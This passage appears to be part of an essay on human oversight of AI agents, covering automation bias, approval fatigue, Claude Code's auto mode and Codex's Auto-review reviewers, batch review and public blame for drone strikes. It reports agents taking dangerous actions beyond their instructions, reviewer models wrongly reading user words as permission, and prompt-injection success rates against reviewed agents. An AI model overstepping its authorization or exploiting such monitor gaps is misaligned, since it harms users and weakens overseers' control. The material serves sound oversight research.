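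Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden mistakes and beginners fixed 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This fits the earlier worry that someone who is good at judging targets may not be good at judging a model.

People also defer to machines when they have the evidence to disagree, a tendency known as automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. A 2012 review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt pooled trials of medical decision support and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by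 26% compared with no advice. That effect is smaller, but comparing wrong advice with no advice measures deference better, since some radiologists would have misread the difficult mammograms without any suggestion.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents makes people worse at it. An agent produces more material than anyone can read, so its user starts approving requests by habit. The user also gets less practice at the work the agent does, and so becomes less able to recognise mistakes. If developers then train the next agent on the user's approvals, they reward whatever a tired person lets through, which is another route to overoptimisation. The argument rests on earlier research, some of it preliminary or self-reported. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search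 engines, and reply that agents take actions instead of just returning results for someone to judge.

If they are right, a commander who hands strike approvals to a model will still gradually lose the skill that made her judgment worth imitating. Her answers to the occasional random case under counterfactual oversight will get worse, and so will any model retrained on them.

The remedies Mitchell and colleagues list include rotating overseers, having people record their own view before they see the machine's output, and planting known errors to see who catches them. Planted errors are especially useful here because an army can give the same ones to the commander and to her model. It can then compare the two on the cases that matter, instead of assuming that she catches every error or none.

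### Coding agents whose approvals come from a model

Anthropic made roughly this comparison before changing its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent writes and runs programs on a user's computer, and used to ask permission before running most commands. In "auto mode", another model reviews the riskier actions and the rest go ahead without review. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that auto mode would be the default for most individual and team subscribers from 14 August. In October the company began extending it to most of its Claude apps. OpenAI's Codex has an optional equivalent, which OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant".

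The stated reason is that people had stopped reading the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of them, and the August announcement put the figure at 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* likewise presents its feature as a way to interrupt users less often.

An attentive user would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so a 97% approval rate does not by itself prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour the company was measuring. At one point in each session, the text of a permission request changed to a plainly dangerous command. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the reviewing model. The following breakdown is inferred from the totals it published.

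| | Model blocked it | Model allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the model caught 89%. Requiring a tester's approval as well as the model's would have raised the total caught only from 937 to 943. The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the model's rate stayed level.

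These testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. Anthropic also sells the product and designed the test. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) treats a company's records as good evidence that a product exists and of what the company's tests found, but weaker evidence that a comparison was fair. Even so, real users would have to be more than six times as vigilant as the testers to match the model. Some surely are, but the approval figures give little reason to think most are.

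Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the test with planted commands, because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work, and because another AI model graded the harm.

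An earlier version of the reviewer did less well on real mistakes. It let through 17% of the 52 cases Anthropic had collected in which Claude tried to do something dangerous that went beyond its instructions. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that the company examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a set of code changes has not necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's shared history. A user checking the action themselves would at least know what they had meant. Anthropic accepts that someone who checks every action carefully may be worse off with auto mode.

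OpenAI reported in April 2026 that its reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests it received during the company's own use of Codex. Including actions that Codex could take without asking, 99.93% of all actions went ahead. If both figures describe the same mix of work, about 8% of actions reached the reviewer. The 99.1% comes from requests that users had approved themselves, so a reviewer that approved everything would have scored 100%. The figure shows that the reviewer seldom blocks actions that users approve. OpenAI tested safety separately, using invented cases. *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (Vaughan, 2026), a software developer's guide, gives a catch rate of 96.1% for malicious behaviour and says that interruptions fall roughly 200-fold.

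Anthropic also paid a company called Trajectory Labs to test both products against web pages and files containing hidden instructions to the agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against recent Claude models with no reviewer, so the result is weak evidence of what auto mode adds. It is stronger evidence of what OpenAI's reviewer adds, because 19.03% of the attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded without it. OpenAI released a new version shortly before Anthropic published these figures.

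### What still goes to a person

When Anthropic's reviewer blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the product goes back to asking the user for approval. If no user is available, the session ends. The reviewer should never approve some actions, such as sending private code to an outside site, so a user who wants one of these done has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Codex also has to find a materially safer route after a refusal, or stop and ask. OpenAI says users still decide which apps Codex may operate on their computers.

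Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who uses auto mode for all his coding but switches back to manual checks when Claude comments on colleagues' work. Anthropic still recommends personally reviewing high-stakes changes to systems that customers depend on.

So people see fewer requests, and the reviewer has already refused many of those they do see. This leaves the reviewer's wrong approvals unchecked. The 110 dangerous commands that both the tester and the model let through would never have gone back to anyone for review. The random checks in counterfactual oversight would eventually find some of them.

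### Whether these reviewers imitate the user

Both products combine written rules with the reviewer's judgement, so neither is a modelled overseer in the strict sense. Anthropic's reviewer follows the company's own template, which has more than 20 default rules about what to block. Users and their employers can change those rules, add exceptions and list the systems they trust. The reviewer also reads the user's messages to work out what they have authorised, and it treats anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised. OpenAI's reviewer judges each planned action in its recent context, under a policy that a company or user can adjust.

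None of this requires predicting which button the user would press. A faithful model of Anthropic's testers would have approved the dangerous command about 86% of the time, and the reviewer did better because it was not imitating them. These products therefore provide fairly good evidence for replacing an inattentive person with a machine that applies sensible rules, but hardly any for replacing a person with a model of that person.

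A defender of modelled overseers could reply that the models should imitate people when they are attentive, not when they are bored. The commander refused requests fairly often, and an army could train the model only on decisions she made early in a shift. Anthropic's data offers some support for this. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude proposed before starting work, compared with 3% of single permission requests. Some of those rejections were probably matters of taste, but people seem to engage more with a plan than with one more request in a long series. A model of a user's responses to plans might preserve something valuable.

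A reviewer that reads the user's messages has one clear advantage over one that relies on the commander's log. If the commander wrote this afternoon that there must be no strikes near the clinic, the reviewer could apply the order tonight without retraining. Her control would then come from an instruction she gave and can change. But somebody has to write the rules for interpreting her instructions. Anthropic wrote them for Claude Code, and for the drones, a contractor might end up deciding what counts as the commander's permission.

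Anthropic's limits on what the reviewer sees would be harder to copy. Anthropic hides Claude's explanations so that Claude can't talk the reviewer into approving a command, and hides the files and web pages Claude has read because they may contain an attacker's instructions. This works because the danger of a command is usually visible in the command itself. An order to fire at a set of coordinates doesn't show who is there, so the commander's model has to look at evidence, which the targeting software may have selected.

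### Reviewing work in batches

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, sets out research priorities agreed by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of AI companies and government institutes. Its companion report on agents accepts that people can't approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends combining approval at chosen points, monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight, depending on how risky and reversible an action is. An agent that proves reliable would gradually need fewer approvals.

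In batch review, the agent finishes a sensible unit of work and a person then examines all the changes together. This works well for code, because a programmer can reject the batch and restore the old version. It works nearly as well for overpaid benefits, if the office holds the letters until an officer has read the week's decisions. Batch review of completed strikes could only prevent later mistakes, but an army could give the commander a plan for the night, with its area, targets and limits, before any drone takes off. The evidence about plans suggests she might examine it more closely than a stream of single requests, and it would show her patterns she couldn't see in any single request, such as a fourth strike on the same village.

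Bengio and colleagues have more reservations about AI-assisted oversight than the recommendation might suggest. Developers of the most advanced models increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety tests, and Bengio and colleagues warn that human operators may struggle to understand and verify the oversight system itself. They treat methods for checking such overseers as a research priority, which implies that adequate ones don't yet exist. Their rule that an agent earns autonomy by performing well has a related weakness. If an AI overseer decides what counts as performing well, it may share a blind spot with the agent.

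### Whom people blame, and what they accept

Better performance would not settle whom people hold responsible. *AI in the Sky*, a 2019 paper by Malle, Magar and Scheutz, presented members of the public with a case similar to the commander's. A missile strike on a terrorist compound would endanger a child, while cancelling the strike would risk a terrorist attack. Depending on the version, a human drone pilot, an AI system or an autonomous drone had to decide. About 72% of respondents were comfortable morally judging the AI, and 51% were comfortable judging the drone.

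Those who were comfortable applied the same standard to the pilot and both machines, and more than 80% said the strike should go ahead. But they distributed blame differently. They tended to see the pilot as part of a chain of command, whose orders could help justify the decision, and were less ready to see the machines that way. Even if an army called its model an extension of the commander, the public might not accept the same excuses for the model as for her.

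When a person and a machine share control, people may blame the person more. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad et al., 2020) described fatal accidents involving cars with two drivers, either of which could be human or machine. If only one driver made an error, respondents blamed that driver more, whether it was human or machine. If a human and a machine both made errors, respondents blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have. A commander who has ten seconds to cancel a strike her model approved could likewise take most of the blame for it. The study shows how people assign blame, which is no reason to think they are right to assign it that way.

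Bigman and Gray concluded from nine studies in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018) that most people don't want machines to make moral decisions in medicine, law, driving or war, even when the decisions turn out well. This aversion was linked to a belief that machines can't fully think or feel, and it weakened when the machine was limited to giving advice. In the firefighting survey, people were comfortable with an agent deciding minor matters but became less comfortable as the moral stakes rose. Attitudes may have softened since 2018, now that more than a billion people use AI.

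These surveys all asked about machines in general, not a machine built to decide as a particular person would. The medics in DARPA's trials preferred an algorithm that resembled them, but they were the ones delegating the decisions. Someone living beside the road might care much less that the model resembles the commander, or might find the resemblance reassuring only after learning what kind of commander she was.
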